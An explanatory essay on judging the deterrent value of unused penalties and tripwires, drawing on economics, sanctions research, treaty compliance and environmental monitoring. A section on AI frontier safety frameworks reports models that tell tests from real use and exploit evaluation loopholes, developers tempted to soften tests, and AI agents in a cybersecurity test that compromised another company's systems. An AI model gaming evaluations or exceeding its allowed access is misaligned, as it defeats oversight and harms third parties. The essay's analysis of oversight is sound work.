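# Judging the deterrent value of penalties and tripwires that have never been triggered

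## What it can mean that a penalty has never been used

Deterrence occurs when someone avoids an act because they expect the response to leave them worse off. Legislatures rely on it when they attach fines to laws, companies when they write damages clauses into contracts, and states when they build sanctions or military guarantees into treaties. Many of these provisions have never been used. An outsider has little evidence of whether such a provision works, because the record can be the same whether everybody takes the threat seriously or nobody fears it.

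A penalty may never have been used because it works. Schelling (1980), an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because it must then be kept, while a threat burdens its maker when it fails. "A successful threat is one that is not carried out," he wrote. A penalty that deters everyone is therefore never used. But an outsider would see the same record if the enforcing agency had lost interest, or if nobody had ever wanted to do the forbidden thing. Joseph Nye, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, gave an example in Project Syndicate's *Dilemmas of Deterrence*. If he hangs a "No Elephants" sign on his front door and finds no elephants inside, how much credit the sign deserves depends on how likely elephants were to come in without it.

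A *penalty* is an unwelcome consequence that a rule, contract or treaty attaches to breaking it. A *tripwire* is a stated condition that, once met, should set off a stated response. The American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War worked roughly this way. Nye notes that it was too small to stop a Soviet invasion, but its presence meant that a strike on the city would kill Americans, which made an American response easier to believe in. A *breach* is conduct that the rule forbids, whether or not anyone sees or punishes it. The *trigger* is the event in which someone formally sets the penalty or response in motion. A *dead letter* is a provision that is still formally in force but changes nobody's behaviour. Most of the difficulty in judging unused penalties arises because outsiders usually see triggers but only sometimes see breaches.

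### The deterrence condition

The standard economic account of when a penalty deters comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker set aside theories about criminal character and assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

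EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence (in money or in satisfaction), f is the money value of the punishment, p is the probability of conviction, and U is the person's utility function. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − p·f. If the alternative is worth nothing, that person offends whenever Y is larger than p·f.

Two changes make the formula more useful for judging an unused penalty. Becker's p combines two events that can fail separately, since somebody has to notice the breach and somebody then has to act on it. Companies and governments can also lose customers, partners and allies over a breach, even if no official ever acts. With both changes in place, a party complies when

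b < p·q·F + R

where b is the party's gain from the breach, p is now the chance of detection alone, q is the chance that a detected breach leads to punishment, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the expected loss of reputation.

The chance of punishment after detection, q, can determine whether a penalty deters. In an invented example, a company would gain $10 million by breaking a rule that carries a $100 million fine. It puts the chance of detection at one in two and q at one in ten, so the expected fine is $5 million. An expected reputational loss of $2 million brings the total to $7 million, so the company breaks the rule even though the fine is ten times its gain. If q rises to three in ten and the rule stays the same, the total becomes $17 million and the company complies.

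The p and q in the condition are the company's own estimates, so a company that expects leniency will not be deterred even if the regulator fully intends to punish it. A regulator that does not intend to punish may still deter companies for years if they believe it will. R also depends partly on detection, because customers cannot react to a breach they never hear about. Poor monitoring therefore tends to weaken a rule's reputational force as well as its legal force.

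Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of punishment matters more than its severity. Estimates he cited for seven felonies in the United States usually supported this view, although in his model it holds only if offenders prefer risk. He also concluded that if offenders care only about the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, a government would do best to push the probability of conviction close to zero and raise the punishment to compensate, because catching people costs money. Such a system would punish hardly anyone, so from outside it would look much like one that had given up on enforcement.

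Schelling derived a related condition from the threatener's side. Suppose the other party gets 0 by giving way, gains 1 by defying the threat, and loses X if the threatener follows through. The other party will give way if the chance of follow-through is greater than 1/(1 + X). With X at 9, anything above 10% is enough, so a penalty can deter even when it is far from certain. Schelling added that an oversized threat is usually superfluous but no burden to the threatener, who never has to act on it if it succeeds. The exceptions are threats that need expensive equipment and threats with a real risk of failure. A very large F in a statute or contract is therefore weak evidence of anything, because drafters can include one with little effort.

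Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, pointed out that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the chance of punishment after bad behaviour minus the chance of punishment after good behaviour. A party that expects the same treatment either way has no reason to behave well. If e is the chance that a compliant party gets punished anyway, the expected penalty in the condition shrinks from p·q·F to (p·q − e)·F. Myerson was writing about states, and he warned that an adversary may decide it is better to fight now if it thinks that respecting a line will lead the other side to move the line forward and demand more.

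### Five explanations of an empty record

In *Dancing in the Dark*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Sweijs and Bertolini (2023) discuss the problem of the dog that didn't bark, named after the Sherlock Holmes story in which a watchdog's silence is the clue. China has not invaded Taiwan, for example, and American deterrence may be the cause. But Beijing may also lack the motive or the means for so complex an operation, or it may be waiting for a better moment while it deals with domestic problems. Sweijs and Bertolini recommend that analysts first establish that the challenger had a plausible motive, means and opportunity, then build a case that it would have attacked without the deterrent threat. They concede that the second step is conjecture, since nobody can rerun history, and that analysts often have to settle for a probable explanation.

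For a penalty attached to a rule, the candidates come to five. Each corresponds to something in the deterrence condition.

*Deterrence works.* A party would gain from a breach but holds back because it expects to lose more than it would gain. Here b is positive, and the party would go ahead if the penalty disappeared. If it would hold back anyway, the penalty did not cause the restraint.

*Nobody was tempted.* The gain b was zero or negative, or concern for reputation alone outweighed it, so F made no difference. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this possibility about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states comply well with little enforcement. They largely accepted the finding but argued that it doesn't show enforcement is unnecessary, because states often write treaties that ask for little beyond what they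 would have done anyway. Such a promise is a *shallow commitment*, and the penalty behind it can go unused forever without anyone having feared it. The penalty may start to matter if circumstances change and b rises, but the fact that it went unused before then gives almost no guide to how it will perform.

*Breaches go unseen.* Parties break the rule, but p is low and no breach is recorded because nobody is in a position to detect one. This explanation is the hardest to exclude from public information, because outsiders usually lack the same access that the enforcer lacks.

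*Breaches are seen and excused.* The enforcer grants a waiver, sends a private warning or decides that the breach is too small or too expensive to pursue. In the condition, p is high and q is low. An outsider who counts only formal penalties will mistake this for compliance, although correspondence, amended contracts or meeting minutes sometimes record the leniency.

*The rule changes before anyone breaks it.* Whoever controls the rule rewrites it to permit conduct that the old text prohibited. No breach occurs, but the rule hasn't restrained anyone, and a count of breaches won't show this. An outsider has to compare versions of the text and check the dates.

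Different explanations can apply to different parties under the same rule. A large bank may fear a fine that a small competitor ignores because it has less to lose and is inspected less often. The explanation can also change over time, for example when a regulator that once punished breaches loses half its inspectors but still receives clean reports.

Judging penalties by the cases in which they were imposed can also mislead, because whether a penalty is imposed depends on whether the threat of it deterred. Statisticians call this a *selection effect*. The lecture notes in Game Theory 101's *Selection Problems* point out that the most frightening economic sanctions never appear in the data because the target gives in first. An analyst who looked only at imposed penalties would be studying mostly the ones that had failed to deter.

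### How much a clean record proves

Bayes' rule can quantify the evidence from an empty record. The analyst estimates how probable the record would be if the penalty worked and how probable it would be if the penalty were a dead letter, then divides the first probability by the second. The result is the factor by which the record should multiply the odds that the penalty works rather than being a dead letter.

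Suppose that a working rule gives a 95% chance of a clean year, meaning one without a visible breach. If the rule is a dead letter and monitoring is poor, the chance might still be 90%, because most breaches stay hidden. Three clean years then shift the odds towards the working rule by a factor of (0.95/0.90)³, or about 1.2, so somebody who began at even odds should end up about 54% confident that the rule works. If monitoring is good, and a dead letter would give only a 40% chance of a clean year, the factor becomes (0.95/0.40)³, or about 13, and the same person should end up about 93% confident.

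The figures for the dead letter depend on the chance that someone commits a breach in a given year and the chance that the breach comes to light. Multiplying the two gives the chance of a visible breach. The table lists the two chances separately and adds a case in which monitoring is good but hardly anyone wants to break the rule. All the numbers are illustrative, and the working rule stays at 95% throughout for simplicity.

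| Situation | Chance of a breach in a year if the rule is a dead letter | Chance that the breach comes to light | Chance of a clean year under a dead letter | Shift in the odds after three clean years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring | 75% | about 13% | 90% | 1.2 to 1 |
| Good monitoring | 75% | 80% | 40% | 13 to 1 |
| Good monitoring, little temptation | 10% | 80% | 92% | 1.1 to 1 |

Good monitoring therefore helps little where temptation is absent. Even if a working rule guaranteed a clean record, the factor in the bottom row would reach only about 1.3 to 1. Waiting is also a poor substitute for better monitoring. Under the top row's assumptions, 48 clean years would shift the odds only as far as three clean years do in the middle row.

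This calculation treats the years as independent, but they seldom are. If a regulator's one informed inspector retires, all the later years become less informative. The calculation also compares only two hypotheses, and one of them, that the rule is a dead letter, covers several different ways a rule can fail. An analyst with better information could give each explanation its own probability of leaving the penalty unused.

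Another approach is to estimate how high the true rate of breaches could be, given that none has appeared. Medical researchers face this problem when a new treatment has produced no serious side effects so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article for surgeons, recommends a rule that the statistician James Hanley described in 1983. If none of n patients has suffered the event, we can be 95% confident that its true probability is at most about 3/n. This "rule of three" is an approximation, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* limits it to samples of more than 30.

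The exact calculation is easy for a smaller number of cases. If an AI developer has released 12 models, and each had a probability r of breaching its safety rules, the chance of no breaches would be (1 − r)¹². This chance is 5% when r is about 22%, which is the upper bound on r at 95% confidence. So a developer that broke its rules in 22% of releases would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record over 12 releases. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 clean releases. The analyst can also choose a different confidence level, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a simple formula over the rule of three partly because the formula allows this. At 80% confidence, the bound for 12 clean releases is about 13%.

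The bound rests on assumptions that rarely hold for rules and companies. It assumes the releases are independent and equally risky, but a company under competitive pressure may be far more likely to cut corners on its thirteenth release than on its first. More seriously, it assumes that every breach would have come to light. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 44%. If they would notice fewer than about 22%, the 12 clean releases set no upper limit. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a burglary survey. If the survey covers 99% of a city's population and finds no burglaries, that is fairly good evidence that burglary is rare, but the same result from 10% of the population is much weaker evidence. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked, and at how many patients for how long, before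 treating a zero as reassuring.

Reading the 22% upper bound as an estimate of how often breaches occur would also be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions. It favours a Bayesian estimate that starts from what is already known, and notes that supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting advice. For the 12 clean releases, starting with every breach rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 7%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common neutral starting point, gives about 4%. With so few observations, the estimate depends heavily on outside knowledge, such as how much the developer stood to gain from a breach and who was checking.

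### Capability thresholds and frontier safety frameworks

AI companies have written tripwires of their own. A *frontier safety framework* is a document in which an AI developer sets out *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model, and says how it will add safeguards or hold back if a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to 2023. Sixteen developers signed a commitment to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of the frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with a high degree of autonomy. Their commitments take an if-then form. For example, if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use CBRN weapons, the developer will tighten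 security, control deployment and monitor use. The promised responses vary widely. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Anthropic tied its safeguards to a ladder of safety levels, Amazon promised not to release a model past a threshold without suitable mitigations, and Meta's highest risk level called for an end to development.

Reaching a capability threshold is not an offence, unlike the conduct that a fine punishes. A developer that trains a more capable model may be doing exactly what it told its investors it would do. It commits a breach only if it then carries on without the response it promised, and the deterrence condition applies at that point. By breaching, the developer avoids the cost of the response, C, which includes the delay, the engineering work and any sales lost to competitors. It therefore keeps its word when C < p·q·F + R. Under a purely voluntary framework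 the fine, F, is zero, so apart from the developer's own wish to avoid harm, only the reputational loss, R, deters a breach. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have since put fines behind some of these duties, which makes F positive.

A threshold's record must also be read differently from a fine's. If a threshold has never been triggered, the models may simply still be too weak, in which case the record is no evidence about the commitment. A trigger followed by the promised response is much more informative, whereas each trigger of a fine means that deterrence has already failed at least once.

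A threshold can influence a developer before any model reaches it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such a case. As its models approached the "High" threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and further security controls. Frameworks are meant to have this effect, but it is hard to be certain that the framework caused it, because a company worried about misuse or bad publicity might have done the same without one.

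A threshold can also delay a model. In the same statement, from 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, which was still in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required the slowdown, and quoted a White House official confirming that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level, and reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. These accounts are considerably better evidence of the threshold's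 effect than an absence of reports would be, although the threshold was not the only cause of delay. OpenAI attributed a separate two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, to an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test had compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The remaining, less welcome effect is that the developer has a reason not to accept that its model has reached the line, since the costly response begins only once it does. It might choose easier tests, postpone them or interpret a borderline result generously. A fine creates a similar motive to conceal a breach, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether the rule applies to them, which a company under an ordinary legal rule usually cannot do. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, with no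 standardised external audits and little public information.

There is some evidence on the other side. Several developers announced in 2025 that their new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. These companies resolved the doubt against their own short-term interest. But the announcements are a selected sample, because a developer that resolved a similar doubt in its own favor would have had nothing to announce.

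A developer can also pass a threshold without knowing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could escape notice before release. The independent evaluator METR assessed public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are becoming harder to measure. As measurement gets harder, an untriggered threshold becomes weaker evidence that the model is still below it, even when the developer reports its results in good faith.

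## Whether there was anything to deter

A penalty can deter only someone who would gain by breaking the rule, so an outsider who finds a clean record has to ask whether anyone was tempted. Selection effects make this hard to judge. Lists of imposed penalties understate deterrence because they leave out the threats that worked, and records of perfect compliance overstate it because they include many rules that required little.

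### Threats that ended before the penalty

Economic sanctions provide the best data on the first effect, because governments often announce the threat as well as the penalty. For years most scholars thought sanctions seldom work. The standard survey, by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, put the success rate at 34% for 1900 to 1990. But *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) pointed out that only five of the survey's 116 cases ended at the threat stage.

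Drezner argued that such surveys miss most of the successes. Both sides lose trade under sanctions, so a target that would rather concede than lose that trade does better to concede before sanctions start, provided it believes the threat. A sender that would rather live with the status quo than impose sanctions does better not to threaten them. If both sides knew each other's preferences and could divide the disputed issue as finely as they liked, every threat would succeed and no sanctions would follow. In practice, one side may misjudge the other, or neither may trust the other to keep a bargain. Sanctions therefore fall disproportionately on governments that were going to hold out.

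Drezner tested this on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards or environmental protection. American law sets out a formal procedure for threats in these areas, so fewer of them go unrecorded. The target made significant concessions in 67% of the cases that ended with the threat and in 42% of those in which sanctions followed. In labour disputes, 15 of 26 threats succeeded, but none of the seven imposed sanctions did. In trade disputes, the success rates were 56% for threats and 33% for sanctions, a difference just short of statistical significance at the 10% level. Targets often conceded at both stages in environmental disputes, which made up 38 of the 60 cases with sanctions and so raised the overall success rate for sanctions. Without environmental disputes, the rates would be 57% for threats and 23% for sanctions.

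A concession counted as significant only if the target carried it out, so a case in which a government changed its trade law but didn't enforce it counted as a failure. Critics such as the political scientist Robert Pape hold that trade disputes differ from security disputes, because less is at stake and nobody is considering military force. Drezner answered that higher stakes would lower the success rate at both stages without changing which stage had the higher rate. He also conceded that senders may keep quiet when they expect a threat to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are.

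*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) covers many more cases and gives a less tidy result. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 involved only threats. Among cases with a known outcome, 37.5% are successes if the target must give in at least partly, and 56% if negotiated settlements also count, although a settlement usually means that the sender gave something up too. The coders also scored each side's outcome on a scale of up to ten. They generally agreed on which side had done better, but the scores themselves were unreliable, and one coder might give the sender 8 and the target 6 where another gave 4 and 3. Under the broader definition, 262 successes came at the threat stage and 314 after sanctions began, so a count of imposed sanctions alone would still include most of the successes.

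*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi 2021) used the same data and reported that 21% of threats succeeded, compared with 33% of imposed sanctions. Much of this apparent reversal of Drezner's finding comes from the choice of denominator. Drezner divided the number of successful threats by the number of cases that ended at the threat stage, which leaves out every threat that failed and led to sanctions. Morgan and Kobayashi divided by all threats. The table applies both methods to both studies and assumes that a threat came first in all of Drezner's cases.

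| Study | Success among cases that ended at the threat stage | Success among all threats | Success among imposed sanctions | Success at either stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drezner | 90 of 135 (67%) | 90 of 195 (46%) | 25 of 60 (42%) | 115 of 195 (59%) |
| Morgan and Kobayashi | 134 of 340 (39%) | 134 of 625 (21%) | 93 of 285 (33%) | 227 of 625 (36%) |

The last two columns give the fairest measure of the selection effect. In Drezner's cases, counting only imposed sanctions would put the success rate of the whole policy, threats included, at 42% instead of 59%. In Morgan and Kobayashi's cases, it would understate the rate by a little under four percentage points. Both sets of cases show the bias, but its size varies a great deal with the kind of dispute.

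Morgan and Kobayashi also doubt the explanation behind it. If targets weigh the sender's resolve, threats should succeed more often when the issue matters more to the sender, but Morgan and Kobayashi found the opposite. They suggest that sanctions fall on private firms, which soon find other suppliers and customers, so a target may wait to see how strictly the sender enforces the rules and then have little reason to concede. Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found more support for the bargaining account. In their analysis, threats did better relative to imposed sanctions when the two governments had close diplomatic ties and the sender was a democracy, both of which should make a threat easier to believe.

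All these studies leave out the threats that most resemble an unused penalty. The United States, for example, has a standing threat of sanctions against any state that sponsors terrorism or tests a nuclear weapon. Morgan and colleagues excluded such threats unless a state broke the law, because most states never consider doing so and counting each of those states as a success would vastly overstate the effect. That was sensible, but it means the success rates cover only governments that had already given somebody a reason to threaten them.

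The United States made its threat to sanction nuclear proliferators credible in the late 1970s by passing laws and then regularly imposing sanctions. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that sanctions since then have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting one. These findings are consistent, because a government that starts a programme despite a credible threat has probably decided that it can bear the sanctions.

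Claims that an unused threat deterred someone are hard to check. Rosenberg and Tama (2019), in *Strengthening the Economic Arsenal*, conceded that Western sanctions had not made Russia give up Crimea, but suggested that the prospect of more sanctions may have helped deter it from pushing deeper into Ukraine. Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022. The threat may still have delayed the invasion, or Russia may not have wanted to go further before then.

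### Which cases count as successful deterrence

Military historians and political scientists have argued over how to tell when deterrence has succeeded. Huth and Russett, in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, defended a count of 58 crises in which a third country had warned a potential attacker that it would defend the victim. In that count, the threat worked in 34 crises. Lebow and Stein, in *Deterrence*, accepted only ten of the cases as genuine, and at most two of those as successes. Both pairs defined deterrence the same way but disagreed about how to show that the attacker had meant to attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible conduct, such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence of serious intent, since governments also move troops to bluff. Huth and Russett objected that their critics had no fixed rules for judging such evidence, so knowing the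 outcome could bias their judgement.

Achen and Snidal (1989) pointed out in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* that a crisis begins only after somebody has challenged the status quo, so a collection of crises leaves out every government that the threat deterred. Historians cannot work out from such cases how often deterrence succeeds, however carefully they study them.

*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) showed that the omission can reverse the apparent effect of a strong threat. It distinguished *general deterrence*, which prevents the first challenge, from *immediate deterrence*, which tries to stop a challenger who has already made one. A government that issues a challenge despite a credible threat must badly want what it is demanding, so further warnings are less likely to make it back down.

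Suppose 100 states would gain between 1 and 100 points from an attack, with one state at each value. A weak defender's threat makes them expect a loss of 20, so the 80 states with more to gain challenge it. The defender then sends troops, which raises the expected loss to 60, and 40 of the 80 back down. A strong defender's threat makes them expect a loss of 80, so only 20 states challenge it. Its troops raise the expected loss to 84, and four of the 20 back down. In all, the strong defender prevents 84 attacks and the weak one 60. But if we count only the crises, the weak defender succeeds in half of them and the strong one in a fifth.

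Fearon concluded that Lebow and Stein's low success rate was roughly what the selection effect predicts, because they had removed many cases in which the threats were not very credible. Similarly, if a regulator's enforcement file shows that the few companies that break a rule ignore every warning, the rule may still be restraining all the others. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* later offered a revised list of crises from 1895 to 1985, with stricter criteria and compromise as a middle outcome, but better criteria cannot add challenges that nobody made to the list.

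### Promises that ask for little

The second selection effect makes the rule look more effective than it is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom wrote about shallow commitments in response to what became known as the managerial school. Abram and Antonia Chayes, its best-known members, concluded in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that sanctions matter little. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that reforms take.

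Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the *depth* of a treaty by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without it. In their model, governments agree to cut tariffs, but each would gain by secretly keeping its own high while the others cut theirs. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a government gains by cheating, so the other members need a heavier punishment to hold the agreement together. In the deterrence condition, b rises with depth, so p·q·F must rise too. Governments that know they cannot punish one another will tend to sign only shallow treaties and then comply with them almost perfectly. High compliance can therefore appear alongside weak enforcement even if deep cooperation would be impossible without enforcement.

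The managerial school replies that treaties also change behaviour in other ways. Regular reporting exposes laggards, technical help makes compliance easier, and ministries and companies that have adapted to a rule gain an interest in keeping it. Such effects would lower b or raise R without any contribution from the penalty. They are also difficult to separate from selection, as a dispute about the International Monetary Fund shows. Members that accept Article VIII of its charter promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted the article imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments usually accepted it once they were already in a position to comply, and that correcting for this greatly reduced the treaty's estimated effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared closely matched countries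 and still found an effect. The treaty probably did change some behaviour, but the raw difference between accepting and non-accepting countries exaggerates how much.

The American chemical industry provides a test of a rule without a penalty. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for breaking them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' and non-members' plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that plants must report to the federal government, weighted them by toxicity, and adjusted for each plant's size and line of business.

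Members' emissions fell, but King and Lenox found no evidence that the programme had sped up the improvement. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. An outsider who saw only the members' falling emissions would have credited the programme with an industry-wide trend.

Later research has been only partly more favourable. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but in a separate study they found that membership reduced accidents. An accident at a company's own plant is expensive for the company, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on its neighbours. The programme may therefore have helped members do what was already in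 their interest, as the managerial school would expect, and failed where b was larger. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared several industries' programmes in 2003 and found that the threat of expulsion helped to keep dirtier companies from joining just to improve their image.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of a treaty penalty that seems to have worked almost without being used. The treaty limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. Article 4 requires members to ban trade in these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The import ban took effect in 1990, and a ban on exports and on some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, followed in 1993. By 2009 every member of the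 United Nations had joined, so there were no countries left to apply the ban to.

The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the ban changed each country's incentives. Without it, a country could stay outside the treaty, benefit from others' protection of the ozone layer, and attract factories from countries with stricter rules. The ban meant that a country outside the treaty would lose trade with every member, and the loss would grow as more countries joined. For example, if joining cost a country $10 million and staying out cost it $200,000 in lost trade for each member, it would stay out of a treaty with 40 members but join one with 60. The first members did not have to act alone, because the treaty entered into force only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Barrett also thought the threat was credible,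 because members' own industries gained from shutting out competitors that had avoided the cost of compliance.

For some countries, though, there was little to deter. Barrett himself cites American government estimates that cutting CFCs would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits, chiefly from avoided skin cancers, even if no other country acted, at a cost of about $21 billion. A country in that position has a negative b and needs no threat. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler went further in 1997 and argued that many countries had already cut their emissions before the treaty required it, and that the protocol may largely have formalized what they were willing to do anyway.

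Falling costs weakened the temptation further. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would phase them out, and substitutes turned out to be cheaper than many had feared. But DuPont had slowed its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and companies had more reason to invest once the treaty let them expect a worldwide market. The trade ban made that market larger and more certain, so it may have caused some of the fall in costs.

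Payments are the stronger rival explanation for poorer countries. China and India, which expected to need many more refrigerators, at first did not join the treaty. In 1990 the members set up a fund of $160 million over three years to help poorer countries comply, and promised to raise it to $240 million if both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had been offered money while facing a growing loss of trade, so it is impossible to tell from their decisions which mattered more.

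The ban's effect is easier to separate from the fund's in South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea exported cars and appliances, did not rely on the fund, and joined in 1992. Duncan Brack, who studied the treaty's trade rules in 1996, reported that concern over the ban was an important reason it joined. Taiwan could not join because the United Nations does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the treaty's timetable to protect its exports. The ban therefore probably did deter exporters with something to gain by staying outside. It may have had little effect on the United States, and its effect on China and India remains uncertain.

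### Estimating the temptation and finding a comparison

The outsider first needs an estimate of what each party would have gained by crossing the line. In the deterrence condition, the official penalty makes the difference only if

R < b < p·q·F + R

Concern for reputation is enough to deter companies whose gain from a breach falls below this range, while those above it would commit the breach despite the penalty. In the earlier example of a $100 million fine with a 15% chance of being imposed, and an expected reputational loss of $2 million, the fine matters only to companies that would gain between $2 million and $17 million from a breach. Companies with less to gain would comply without the fine, so their clean record is not evidence that it works.

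For CFCs, an analyst could multiply the extra cost of substitutes by the amount a country expected to use, then add any business the country hoped to win from those with stricter rules. For a company, useful evidence includes how it behaved before the rule, the cost of complying, and how hard it lobbied for exemptions. The estimate should cover the period when the rule was in force, because a new competitor or a cheaper substitute can change b within months.

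The next step is to find similar parties without the rule and compare how the two groups changed. If companies under a rule cut their emissions by 30% and otherwise similar companies cut theirs by 25%, the rule can be credited with about five percentage points. The groups must also be similar in whatever led members to join. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, while the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII attracted countries that were ready to comply, so a simple comparison would understate the effect of Responsible Care and overstate that of Article VIII.

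Such a comparison measures the effect of everything that comes with a rule, including publicity and technical help. To isolate the effect of the penalty, an analyst needs parties that are subject to the same rule but not the penalty, or the same parties before lawmakers added the penalty. Outsiders can also be poor comparisons if the threat reaches them. Taiwan was formally outside the Montreal Protocol, but the threat of the trade ban reached it, so an analyst who treated it as free of the ban would have concluded that the ban did nothing.

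## Whether a breach would be detected

As the earlier Bayesian example showed, a clean record is informative only to the extent that a breach would have shown up in it. Rules rarely state the chance of detection, p, so an outsider has to estimate it from how the monitoring works.

Detection usually takes several steps. Somebody has to measure the conduct, do so while the breach is happening, record the result honestly, and pass it to whoever can act on it. The probability of detection, p, is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the enforcer learns of only about 41% of breaches. One bad step can bring p close to zero. For example, expensive instruments are of little use if the company under inspection decides when to run them.

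### Missing measurements and known schedules

A monitored party can avoid recording a breach by not taking readings when one is likely. Local governments in the United States run many of the air pollution monitors that determine whether their own areas meet federal standards, and regulators tolerate some missing data. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped sampling more often on days when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer samples on alert days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. An outsider who examined only the recorded readings would miss this pattern, so it helps to check whether the gaps fall on the days when a breach was most likely.

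A monitor that never misses a scheduled reading can still give a false picture if polluters know the schedule. To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure airborne particles only once every six days, and it publishes the calendar before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days in the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap did not appear around sites that took readings every day, and it disappeared when a six-day site shut down, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

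The monitors were least representative when a violation was most likely. There was almost no gap when a county's air had recently been clean, but the gap was more than 7% when the previous month's readings had exceeded the annual standard. Cities were also about 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. Local governments can lose federal highway money if their area stays above the limit, and Zou suggests that they helped to coordinate the reductions.

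The size of the gap is approximate because the satellite passed over only once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measured particles in the whole column of air rather than at ground level. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. More frequent readings would therefore probably help, but the EPA once estimated that a site with daily readings costs about $41,000 a year, compared with about $21,000 for one with readings every six days.

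### Auditors paid by the companies they check

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'. Near the end of the experiment,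 the colleges made similar visits to a sample of plants still under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors.

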